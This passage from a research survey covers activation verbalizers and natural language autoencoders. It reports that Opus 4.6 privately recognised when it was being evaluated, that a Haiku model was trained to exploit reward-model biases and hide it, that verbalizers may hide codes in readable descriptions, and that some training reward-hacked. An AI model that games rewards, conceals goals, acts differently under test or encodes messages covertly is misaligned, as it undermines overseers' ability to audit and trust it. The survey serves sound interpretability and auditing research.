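| Take activations for the same words in two different situations | The verbalizer depends on the nearby words |
| Use a target that has learned different facts from the verbalizer | The answers describe the verbalizer's knowledge |

The conference paper recommends the test without activations as a standard check. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* ran this test by removing the adapter's output but keeping the fine-tuned reader. The reader still did fairly well on classification questions, so part of its success there came from learning what typical answers look like. It did much worse on specific facts and summaries because it needed the activation for those.

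For the third row, suppose the robot writes "I will take the next turn" on two trips, once because the aisle is blocked and once because its battery is low. The engineer gives the verbalizer only the activations for that sentence and asks for the reason. A verbalizer that relies on those words cannot distinguish the trips. One that gives the right reason both times is using information beyond those words, although that information could still be an earlier mention of the pallet that attention carried forward.

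Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues propose a version of the last control that requires no invented people. The engineer collects questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when given the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer after receiving the target's activations, the activations must have caused the switch.

### Whether a model reads itself best

Most verbalizers are copies of their targets. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a model has an advantage in describing its own states. They fine-tuned models to describe what an internal feature encodes, how internal activations affect the output, and which input tokens influence an answer. The descriptions used as correct answers came from existing interpretability methods, so they can only be as accurate as those methods.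 After training on tens of thousands of examples, a model generally explained itself better than another model did, even a much more capable one. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to a model's privileged access to its own internals.

A simpler advantage is that a copy uses the same numbering as its target. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations directly, it named the right sport 20% of the time, compared with 84% when Llama read its own. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* translates between the two numberings and finds that models read each other's activations largely as well as their own. This suggests that much of a copy's advantage in reading text from activations comes from the shared numbering. The same may not be true for the harder questions that Li, Guo and colleagues asked, which covered how the model computes its answers as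 well as what it had read.

In these studies, a copy of the model reads stored activations. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, instead asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, about its own activations while it was running. To get a vector for "soccer", they recorded the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other nouns. They added such vectors to the model's activations while it processed a question about whether someone had injected a concept. They didn't add them while it wrote the answer, so the vectors couldn't directly push the output towards a particular word.

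The untrained model answered "yes" in 37% of the cases with an injected concept and in 75% of those without one. After training on 300 nouns, it detected injections of 50 new nouns with 100% accuracy. A version also trained to name the concept named it correctly in 84.6% of the cases with an injection, and never named a concept in the cases without one. Some of its errors were close, such as "perspicuity" for "perception".

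Detecting an injection and naming it seem to be separate skills. The version trained only to detect injections named 2.6% of them. It could have learned to detect unusual activations without learning what they encoded.

Thompson and colleagues looked for signs that the trained models could do more with an injected concept than report it. They asked the models to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a given word, and measured how strongly the activations pointed towards that word's vector. Neither kind of training made a statistically significant difference. They also asked the models for a property of the injected concept without naming it, and tested each question on only six words. The version trained to name concepts answered "Popes" when "popes" was injected and it was asked whether the concept was living or nonliving. It also said concrete was living, and gave "champions"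 as the opposite of "champions".

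## Rewarding descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt

LatentQA and activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, but researchers have such answers for only some activations. If the warehouse robot stops in front of an empty aisle, no annotator can write the correct description of its hidden vector to train a second network on.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic train a network to describe activations without giving it correct descriptions to match. A second network tries to rebuild each activation from the description alone, and the closer it gets, the higher the first network's reward. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it from the compressed form. Here the compressed form is a few paragraphs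 of English, so the researchers call the pair of networks a natural language autoencoder.

### The training loop

Both networks start as copies of the language model under study, the target. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, with the target's activation h in place of one token, and writes a description z. The reconstructor contains only the target's layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z and returns a vector AR(z). All activations are scaled to length 1, and training repeats four steps:

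1. Run ordinary text through the target and record activations at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through.
2. Let the verbalizer write several descriptions of each activation.
3. Regression step: use gradient descent to move AR(z) closer to h for every description z.
4. Reinforcement-learning step: give each description the reward −‖h − AR(z)‖², the negative sum of the squared differences, and make the better-scoring descriptions more probable.

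The fourth step needs reinforcement learning because a gradient can't pass back through a random choice of words. Each step treats the other network as fixed.

Suppose the robot's activation has only two numbers, h = (0.8, 0.6), and the verbalizer writes two descriptions of it. The reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.8) for "aisle blocked", an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and (0, 1) for "battery low", an error of 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80. The rewards are −0.08 and −0.80. GRPO, which the researchers used for the open models, normalises these to 1 and −1, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write "aisle blocked". The regression step moves the reconstructor's output for both descriptions towards (0.8, 0.6).

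Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the average error is 0.15, FVE is 0.7.

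Untrained copies of the target write nonsense about a middle-layer activation, because they have never received one in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with supervised training, called the warm start. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, read passages cut off at a random point and listed the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write this list from the activation for the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the activation from the list.

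FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of reinforcement learning. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised it by roughly the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100s.

### What keeps the text readable

The reward doesn't require English, because the description affects the loss only through AR(z). A verbalizer and reconstructor that work well together would have the same loss if every word the verbalizer wrote were replaced according to a fixed code and the reconstructor reversed the code before reading. The situation is the same in Lewis's signalling game, but here there are far more codes to choose from. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes the comparison explicit by treating the training as a referential game in which the receiver rebuilds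 the target instead of picking it from a set.

The descriptions are readable because of the warm start and a penalty. After the warm start, the pair already uses a code that people can read, so reinforcement learning is less likely to produce a different one. The penalty, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, lowers the verbalizer's reward when its word probabilities move away from those of a reference model. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough further training would probably garble their current verbalizers' text too, though they have not observed this.

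They have observed a milder form of language drift, a steady decline in writing quality during training. The use of a logarithm in the reward may contribute to it. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the verbalizer's actual reward is the negative logarithm of the squared error, so reducing an error from 0.02 to 0.01 earns as much as reducing it from 0.8 to 0.4. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had introduced the logarithm to deal with a few activations of extreme length, but scaling activations to length 1 already solves that problem. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower, but the descriptions were much better written at the same FVE.

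### What the descriptions reveal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions improve as reconstruction improves. They built five evaluations around information they expected the activations to encode, such as traits of the user that the text implies. Scores rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but some gains were small. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 verbalizer improved only from 83% to 86%, so it had almost all of this ability before reinforcement learning. The researchers also note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five evaluations. The results therefore show that the descriptions became more informative, but not that they contain anything a reader wouldn't get from the text itself.

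Editing a description provides a test of the target's own processing. Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, computed the difference

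Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description),

and pushed the target's activation at the line break in that direction. When the push was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

Pushing an activation towards "mouse" might make the word more likely everywhere, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. A second edit avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at the end of the formula. The resulting push made odd answers more common than a random push did, although the edit didn't specify an odd answer. However, the original tendency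 to give even numbers depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Signs that a model knows it is being tested

Developers test language models for harmful behaviour before release, but the results mean less if a model recognises the test and behaves differently. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this unverbalized awareness in Opus 4.6. For each conversation, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the conversation as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation.

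In 10 of 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of conversations as showing awareness of being tested. In 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged two of the 50 ordinary programming conversations in a control set, and both were about designing evaluations.

Nobody can check what the model represented about its situation, so the researchers tested the measure by changing the situation. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were within the noise. The measure also moved as expected in all six evaluations where they pushed activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested.

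These results support using the measure to compare evaluations, but its absolute values mean little. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, sampling 50 descriptions per conversation would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations. The measure can also miss awareness of being tested. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote about its suspicions more often than the sampled descriptions revealed them. The written suspicion took up a small part of a long response, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it.

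### Finding a hidden goal

For a harder test, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden goal. The model had first been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. It was then trained to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

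Agents that could use a verbalizer and talk to the model succeeded in some runs without seeing any of its training data. Typically, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found a description of it as a known reward-model bias. Agents with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a fixed list of features, did not reliably do better than agents without one. The verbalizer also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help those that could search only the part containing the invented documents, where searching for "reward model" was enough.

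The verbalizer started as a copy of the model with the hidden goal, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. It could have added this information itself when an activation encoded something about chocolate, a weakness that Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found in question-answering verbalizers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result to mean that training drew out the model's hidden knowledge. An auditor who only needs to discover the goal might not care whether the information came from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights, but the result doesn't show that the activation contained it.

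### Descriptions, questions and probes

Describing an activation without a question avoids suggesting an answer, as an auditor might by asking an activation oracle whether the model takes the user for a Russian speaker. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask. The descriptions led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

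They also trained their Opus 4.6 verbalizers to answer questions, using LatentQA data. The resulting oracles did better than one trained on the questions alone, but oracles that had first learned to reproduce the text before an activation were often just as good and took less computing power to train. More reinforcement learning didn't consistently help, and a verbalizer that had only been through the warm start sometimes made a better oracle. Rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by 10%.

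Chalnev developed almost the same method independently and was less impressed by the descriptions. *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, an interim report, applies it to the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, with descriptions of up to 128 tokens. On six yes-or-no classification tasks, Chalnev compared a linear probe with GPT-5, which answered after reading the description. All figures are for the activation at the text's last token.

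| Task | Linear probe | From the description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probes did better in every comparison. The verbalizer failed on languages partly because it was trained only on English text, and adding other languages raised its score to 78.5%. A test modelled on one in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* used multiplications such as "4 * 7 =". When the answer had two digits, the descriptions never contained it, although a linear probe could read its first digit from the same activations every time. Chalnev concludes that someone who knows in advance what to ask should train a probe.

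### True themes and invented details

Some of Chalnev's descriptions get the structure of a text right but the details wrong. For a text in which Alice gave away apples, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same kind of confabulation. They used Haiku 4.5 to extract checkable claims from descriptions of ordinary text and compare them with the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For instance, the description of a passage about Korean historical records referred to a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The share of false claims hardly changed during training.

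Two kinds of evidence can help readers judge whether a claim in a description is true. First, claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Second, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstructor's output more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to settle individual cases.

The descriptions also copy parts of the input, sometimes whole sentences. They cannot copy all of it, because they are under 500 tokens long and the training texts were longer. Chalnev nonetheless thinks the reward favours guessing at the input text, a form of text inversion, because the reconstructor is a version of the target and will produce a similar activation when given similar text.

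### Why rebuilding an activation doesn't require a true description

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. A wrong description can also identify the activation, and it would still earn the full reward. Similarly, in the game of Lazaridou and colleagues, the word "dolphin" led people to the right picture, which showed the sea.

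Two tests on released verbalizers for Qwen2.5-7B support this argument. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction suffered. The original descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim made a noticeable difference in only about 2% of cases. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, while hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the description, and that the activations often lack the details the verbalizer supplies. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a check with topics that the activations were known to encode, the method detected the topic only 28% of the time.

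Denamganaï used the reconstructor to compare descriptions. It scored each description c against an activation h by the cosine similarity between AR(c) and h. The table shows how often the original description scored higher than an alternative.

| Alternative | Original scored higher |
|---|---|
| Description of a different conversation | 100% |
| Original with one claim made false | 60.2% |
| Original with one word swapped mechanically | 48–51% |

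The first row comes from 320 comparisons over 40 conversations. The second row has a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so that result could be due to chance. In one conversation, the false version replaced "trademark" with "copyright" and changed nothing else.

A one-word edit that makes a claim false barely increases the reconstruction error, because it moves the reconstruction almost at right angles to the existing error. The reconstruction already misses the activation by 22 degrees, and the edit moves it by about 1.6 degrees, so the new error should be roughly √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees. This matches the measured increase from false claims, which averaged 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases, which left every claim true, increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

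Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. Since verbalizers often invent details, some edits may have replaced one false claim with another, which would push the result towards 50%. The study is also a draft, it covers only one verbalizer, and the claims it tested were all about the content of the conversation. It is unknown whether the reconstructor could do better with claims about the model's plans.

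### Codes hidden in readable text

A description could look like ordinary English and still carry a private message, for instance through its choice of synonyms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change reduced FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. FVE fell a lot when they shortened descriptions to two or three sentences or removed contradictory claims, but these changes also remove information that anyone could read.

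Denamganaï had another model rewrite descriptions while keeping their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description, while shuffling the individual words moved it by 15.2%. Denamganaï takes this as a sign that any private convention lies in word order, though shuffling also destroys a sentence's ordinary meaning. About 5% of the rewrites seriously damaged the reconstruction, moving it by more than 25% of that distance, and nothing visible in the text predicted which ones would.

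These results make it unlikely that much of the information depends on exact wording, the order of paragraphs or the use of English. They can't rule out a code that uses the meaning of the words. Suppose the robot's verbalizer writes "battery low" whenever the load is heavy. The regression step will teach the reconstructor to rebuild "heavy load" from those words. A paraphrase such as "the battery is almost empty" or a French translation would keep the false claim, so the reconstruction would hardly suffer. A small drop in average FVE is also compatible with a code that carries very little information, and a single bit would be enough to distinguish honest from deceptive behaviour.

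Codes of this kind occur in small, artificial settings. Dingeto trained pairs on stories made by filling the slots of a template, so the truth of every claim was known. All five runs of ordinary training produced false wording that the reconstruction depended on. In one case, the verbalizer used a slot whose value appeared only later in the text, so the activation could not yet have encoded it.

Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's descriptions. For the slots with codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The new reconstructor could still use true claims. Paraphrasing can't replace this test, because a new reconstructor has not learned that "battery low" means a heavy load. There is no sign so far that large verbalizers use such codes.

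### Rewarding other things

If reconstruction doesn't reward true details, researchers can reward them directly. In Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, the standard is the text that produced the activation, and their method, AVPO, works in two stages. First, a model writes eight attempts to rebuild the text from a single activation. The score for each attempt depends on three things:

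- whether another model can answer a question about the gist from it
- whether that model can answer a question about a detail
- how well its names and numbers match those in the source

Training then makes the better attempts more likely than the worse ones. In the second stage, a separate model answers questions using only the rebuilt text, so an engineer can see whether an error came from reading the activation or answering the question.

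With Qwen3-4B reading Llama-3.1-8B, AVPO scored 62.5% on gist and 62.3% on details. The best earlier method, the universal verbalizer with Llama as its own reader, scored 45.4% and 53.1%. In a separate test on clinical summaries, AVPO invented patients' names far less often than verbalizers trained on questions. However, after the preference training, 36.6% of outputs consisted largely of repeated phrases, up from 1.5%. The model that supplied the rewards also graded the main test, so part of the gain may come from learning what that model rates highly.

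The drawback of AVPO's fix for false details is that it deliberately rewards text inversion. It rewards a reader for recovering the sentence about the pallet in aisle 4, but not for discovering what the robot has concluded from it.

Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward went up, but an independent audit found no improvement, because the verbalizer had only learned to split and merge sentences in ways that raised the score. Changing the target model worked better. Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds an auxiliary loss during the target's training so that simple linear outputs can predict selected content from its activations. New verbalizers for these targets stated that content correctly almost every time in the artificial stories, and the codes disappeared.

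On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, new verbalizers conveyed the selected content correctly only 44 to 46% of the time. The greater benefit was that a probe could check their descriptions. When an adversary edited descriptions to include false claims while keeping a high reconstruction score, a probe on the RECAP model distinguished the false claims from the true ones with an AUROC of 95%, compared with 51% on an ordinary model. But this check works only for content that someone chose before training.

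### Reading a fine-tuned copy

Verbalizers are expensive to train, so an auditor would like to reuse one on fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained for. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried this on twelve models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. They used the verbalizers released for the original models without changing them, and gave all twelve models the same prompts, which didn't contain the secret words.

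On identical text, the descriptions contained the model's own secret word at 12 to 25% of tokens and another model's secret word at no more than 2.8%. The verbalizer could not have gotten the word from the text or from its own training, since it had never learned which model had which secret word. This is much stronger evidence that the verbalizer reads the activations than the result of the auditing experiment with the hidden goal.

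Reusing a verbalizer on a fine-tuned model doesn't always work. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that FVE held up well for lightly fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts related to the secret. The verbalizer failed on a version of Qwen that had been further trained extensively on computer code.

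They then asked the verbalizers to describe what fine-tuning had changed. For the same token of the same text, they computed

Δ = h(fine-tuned model) − h(original model)

and inserted Δ in place of an ordinary activation. The verbalizers had never been trained on differences, so the researchers first tested them on word arithmetic of the "king" minus "man" plus "woman" kind. At the most informative token, 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word and almost none mentioned the subtracted one. With Δ, the descriptions recovered the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models, often from tokens before the user's message had begun.

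Blasi Núñez and colleagues also added a label-prediction reward, giving the verbalizer a bonus α whenever its description contained the right word:

r = −(reconstruction error) + α·m,

where m is 1 if the word appears and 0 if it doesn't. They trained on six secret words, mixed with word-arithmetic examples, and tested on seven others. With α = 1, descriptions of the Qwen models named the correct secret word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%, while wrong secret words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The target's weights stayed fixed, so this bonus could not change its behaviour, but it did affect what the verbalizer left out. The Qwen descriptions became less likely to mention that the model was hiding something.

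Broader changes were harder to find. An agent using the descriptions averaged 2.67 out of 5 at identifying the change in three Qwen models trained to give harmful advice. An agent using an activation oracle scored 3.18, and the best method, which combines several simpler tools for analysing activation differences, scored 3.55. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The descriptions usually opened with the text's genre and format, and mentioned the subject of the harmful advice only in passing, probably because the warm start's instructions suggested genre as a feature to list.

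### Choosing which tokens to describe

Describing every token is slow. The Claude verbalizers write about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. To find a way to choose tokens in advance, Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million descriptions for four collections of conversations. The threats in these conversations were lies, secret words, and attempts to hijack a model's instructions. In three of the collections, only 1 to 30% of the descriptions mentioned the threat.

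The researchers computed 13 signals from the model's predictions, attention and activations, and tested how well each located the useful tokens. A predictor that used only a token's position and its role in the chat, such as user message or reply, beat the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and collection. In three of the four collections, describing only the 5% of tokens this predictor ranked highest achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing every token. The predictor was trained on labelled examples in which the threat always appeared in the same part of the conversation, so an auditor looking for an unfamiliar threat could not rely on describing so few tokens.

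## Representations for which there is no human word

Probes and verbalizers have to label representations with words that people already have, and some representations may not fit any of those words.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Labels and representations both sort situations into classes. Two situations belong to the same label class if the same word applies to both, and to the same machine class if the system encodes them alike and responds to them in the same way. A label fits a representation if and only if the two classes contain the same situations. A set of labels can fail to fit in three ways.

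The labels can be too coarse. Suppose the warehouse robot distinguishes four grades of fragile load and drives at a different speed for each, while the warehouse staff call them all "load fragile". The robot's label is always correct, but if the four grades are equally common, a foreman who reads it has a one-in-four chance of guessing the speed.

A representation can also group situations differently from any human word. Suppose a pattern in the robot's hidden vector is active whenever hard braking would be dangerous, as it is with steel crates on a wet ramp or loose glassware, but not with glassware packed in foam. In 100 trips, the pattern is active on 30, 20 with loose glassware and 10 with steel crates, and inactive on another 10 with packed glassware. "Load fragile" is the closest label, but if an engineer attaches it to this pattern, the display wrongly shows it on the 10 trips with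 steel and omits it on the 10 with packed glassware. If he instead trains the robot to print "load fragile" correctly, the robot has to compute fragility separately, and the pattern that controls the brakes still has no name.

Finally, people can lack the concept altogether. Perhaps a flutter in the wheel motors' current, which nobody has noticed, tends to come half a minute before a jam, and the robot has learned to turn back when it occurs. A probe that must divide all its probability among "aisle blocked", "battery low" and "load fragile" will still favour one, probably "aisle blocked", because the robot also turns back for blocked aisles. The foreman sees an empty aisle, concludes that the robot is mistaken, and sends it on until it jams. Adding "other" to the list would prevent the false label, but the foreman still wouldn't know about the flutter.

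### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose dealing with such mismatches by inventing words. Their argument has five premises:

1. People and machines form different concepts. Each side has some that the other lacks, and even those that seem shared would turn out to differ on close inspection.
2. Understanding and controlling a machine are therefore problems of communication. People need to refer to its concepts and to convey their own.
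3. Communication requires a middle level of abstraction. Anyone with a network's weights has its exact computation, but that isn't the same as understanding it, while a very general remark about its style doesn't help to control it. Words that survive in a language tend to be specific enough to inform and general enough to reuse.
4. Familiar words invite people to see human concepts in machines. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. An invented name would have reminded researchers that the match was only partial.
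5. Words combine with other words. English speakers can build "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house", but not from a paragraph that defines a house.

The argument depends most on the first premise, which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume. Their main example is move 37 of the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players. A program that improves by playing against itself has an obvious opportunity to form concepts of its own, but it is less clear how often this happens in a language model trained on human writing. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider the objection that larger models will converge on human concepts, and reply that systems that outperform people will widen the gap between machine and human concepts. That is a reason to expect some gap, but it doesn't show how much of a model's processing uses concepts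 that people don't have.

The fourth premise is also weaker than it looks, because someone has to explain the invented name, usually with existing words, whose associations carry over to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They add that a new word will succeed only if its concept lies just beyond what the learner already knows.

### Teaching a frozen model a new word

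Before its first layer, a language model looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. Neologism learning adds a new token and trains only its embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, used the method to teach words to the small model Gemma-3-4B:

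1. They chose a concept, such as single-sentence answers, and had a stronger model write 2,100 answers that showed it.
2. They added "Give me a … answer" to each question, with the new word in the gap. Its embedding began as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
3. They adjusted the new embedding by gradient descent to make the chosen answers more probable, both in themselves and relative to Gemma's usual answers.
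4. They asked Gemma what the new word meant.
5. They put Gemma's definition in place of the new word and measured whether it changed the answers in the same way.

The last step is called plug-in evaluation. Its score is

(result − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result),

so 0% means that the definition had no effect and 100% means that the answers matched the examples.

In an early trial, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers. It gave "lack", which they took for a failure. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, whose median answer shrank from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because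 these two models respond to the ordinary English word as a request for brevity, and people would not.

The table gives the scores for seven concepts. For the long definitions, Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the answers into a single instruction.

| Concept | New word | Long definition | Most common synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
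| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

Gemma had never seen the new words paired with descriptions of these concepts, so it is surprising that the long definitions work so well. But a definition can produce the right behaviour without stating the right meaning. The definition for wrong answers recommends random strings of characters, misspellings and a tone that may be "overtly enthusiastic and slightly confused". An instruction to print random characters will produce wrong answers whatever the new word means. Gemini may also have inferred some meanings from the style of Gemma's replies, as the researchers suspect happened with "like".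 *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about this work, states that the conditions under which models can define their new words are still unknown.

People already have words for all seven concepts, so these experiments don't show that the method can convey a concept people have no word for. Two other experiments come closer. In one, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had an earlier Gemma model score its own answers, and trained a new word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they then asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, the answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's own scoring, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not". The difference is small, but the training data contained no negated requests, so the word did combine with ordinary English to some extent.

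In the other experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the new word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. For short answers, a familiar concept, the examples worked better, at 92% against 74%. New words may therefore be most useful for concepts that are hard to demonstrate. But in this test Gemma learned the word from people's data, and a person who reads the word still doesn't know which answers Gemini would rate as more probable.

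### Chess concepts taught without names

People have learned concepts from a machine in at least one experiment, which used examples instead of words. Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that strong players might not know. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the activations z⁺ along the line of play that AlphaZero chose with the activations z⁻ along lines it rejected, and searched for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

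v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. The idea is that AlphaZero chose its line because the line contained more of some concept, and that v is the direction of that concept. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

Most of these vectors were useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters:

- Teachability: they trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, then tested how often it chose the full version's move in new positions of the same kind. Training on random positions served as the comparison. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
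- Novelty: they rebuilt each remaining vector from directions found in AlphaZero's own games and from directions found in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1%.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages and the number of puzzles.

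| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, a rise of 21 percentage points. The standard error would be about 9 points if the answers were independent, but they come in clusters of four per concept and player, so the real uncertainty is larger. The later puzzles may also have been easier. Unlike the weaker program, no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. The study makes it plausible that experts can learn some machine concepts from a handful of examples. It can't show what share of AlphaZero's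 concepts people could learn, and the teachability filter had already discarded nearly all the candidates.

### The part a model is ready to put into words

For language models, researchers can ask how much of an activation the model itself is in a position to express. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a tiny change in a middle-layer activation h at token t changes the final-layer activation at that token and every later one, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

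J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t.

The final layer's activation determines the model's next word through a table of weights, W. The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation h by J, a Jacobian averaged over texts, and then by W. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score for how strongly h disposes the model to produce it, now or later. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to use a word from the effects of any one text. The researchers use "J-space" for whatever a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can express together.

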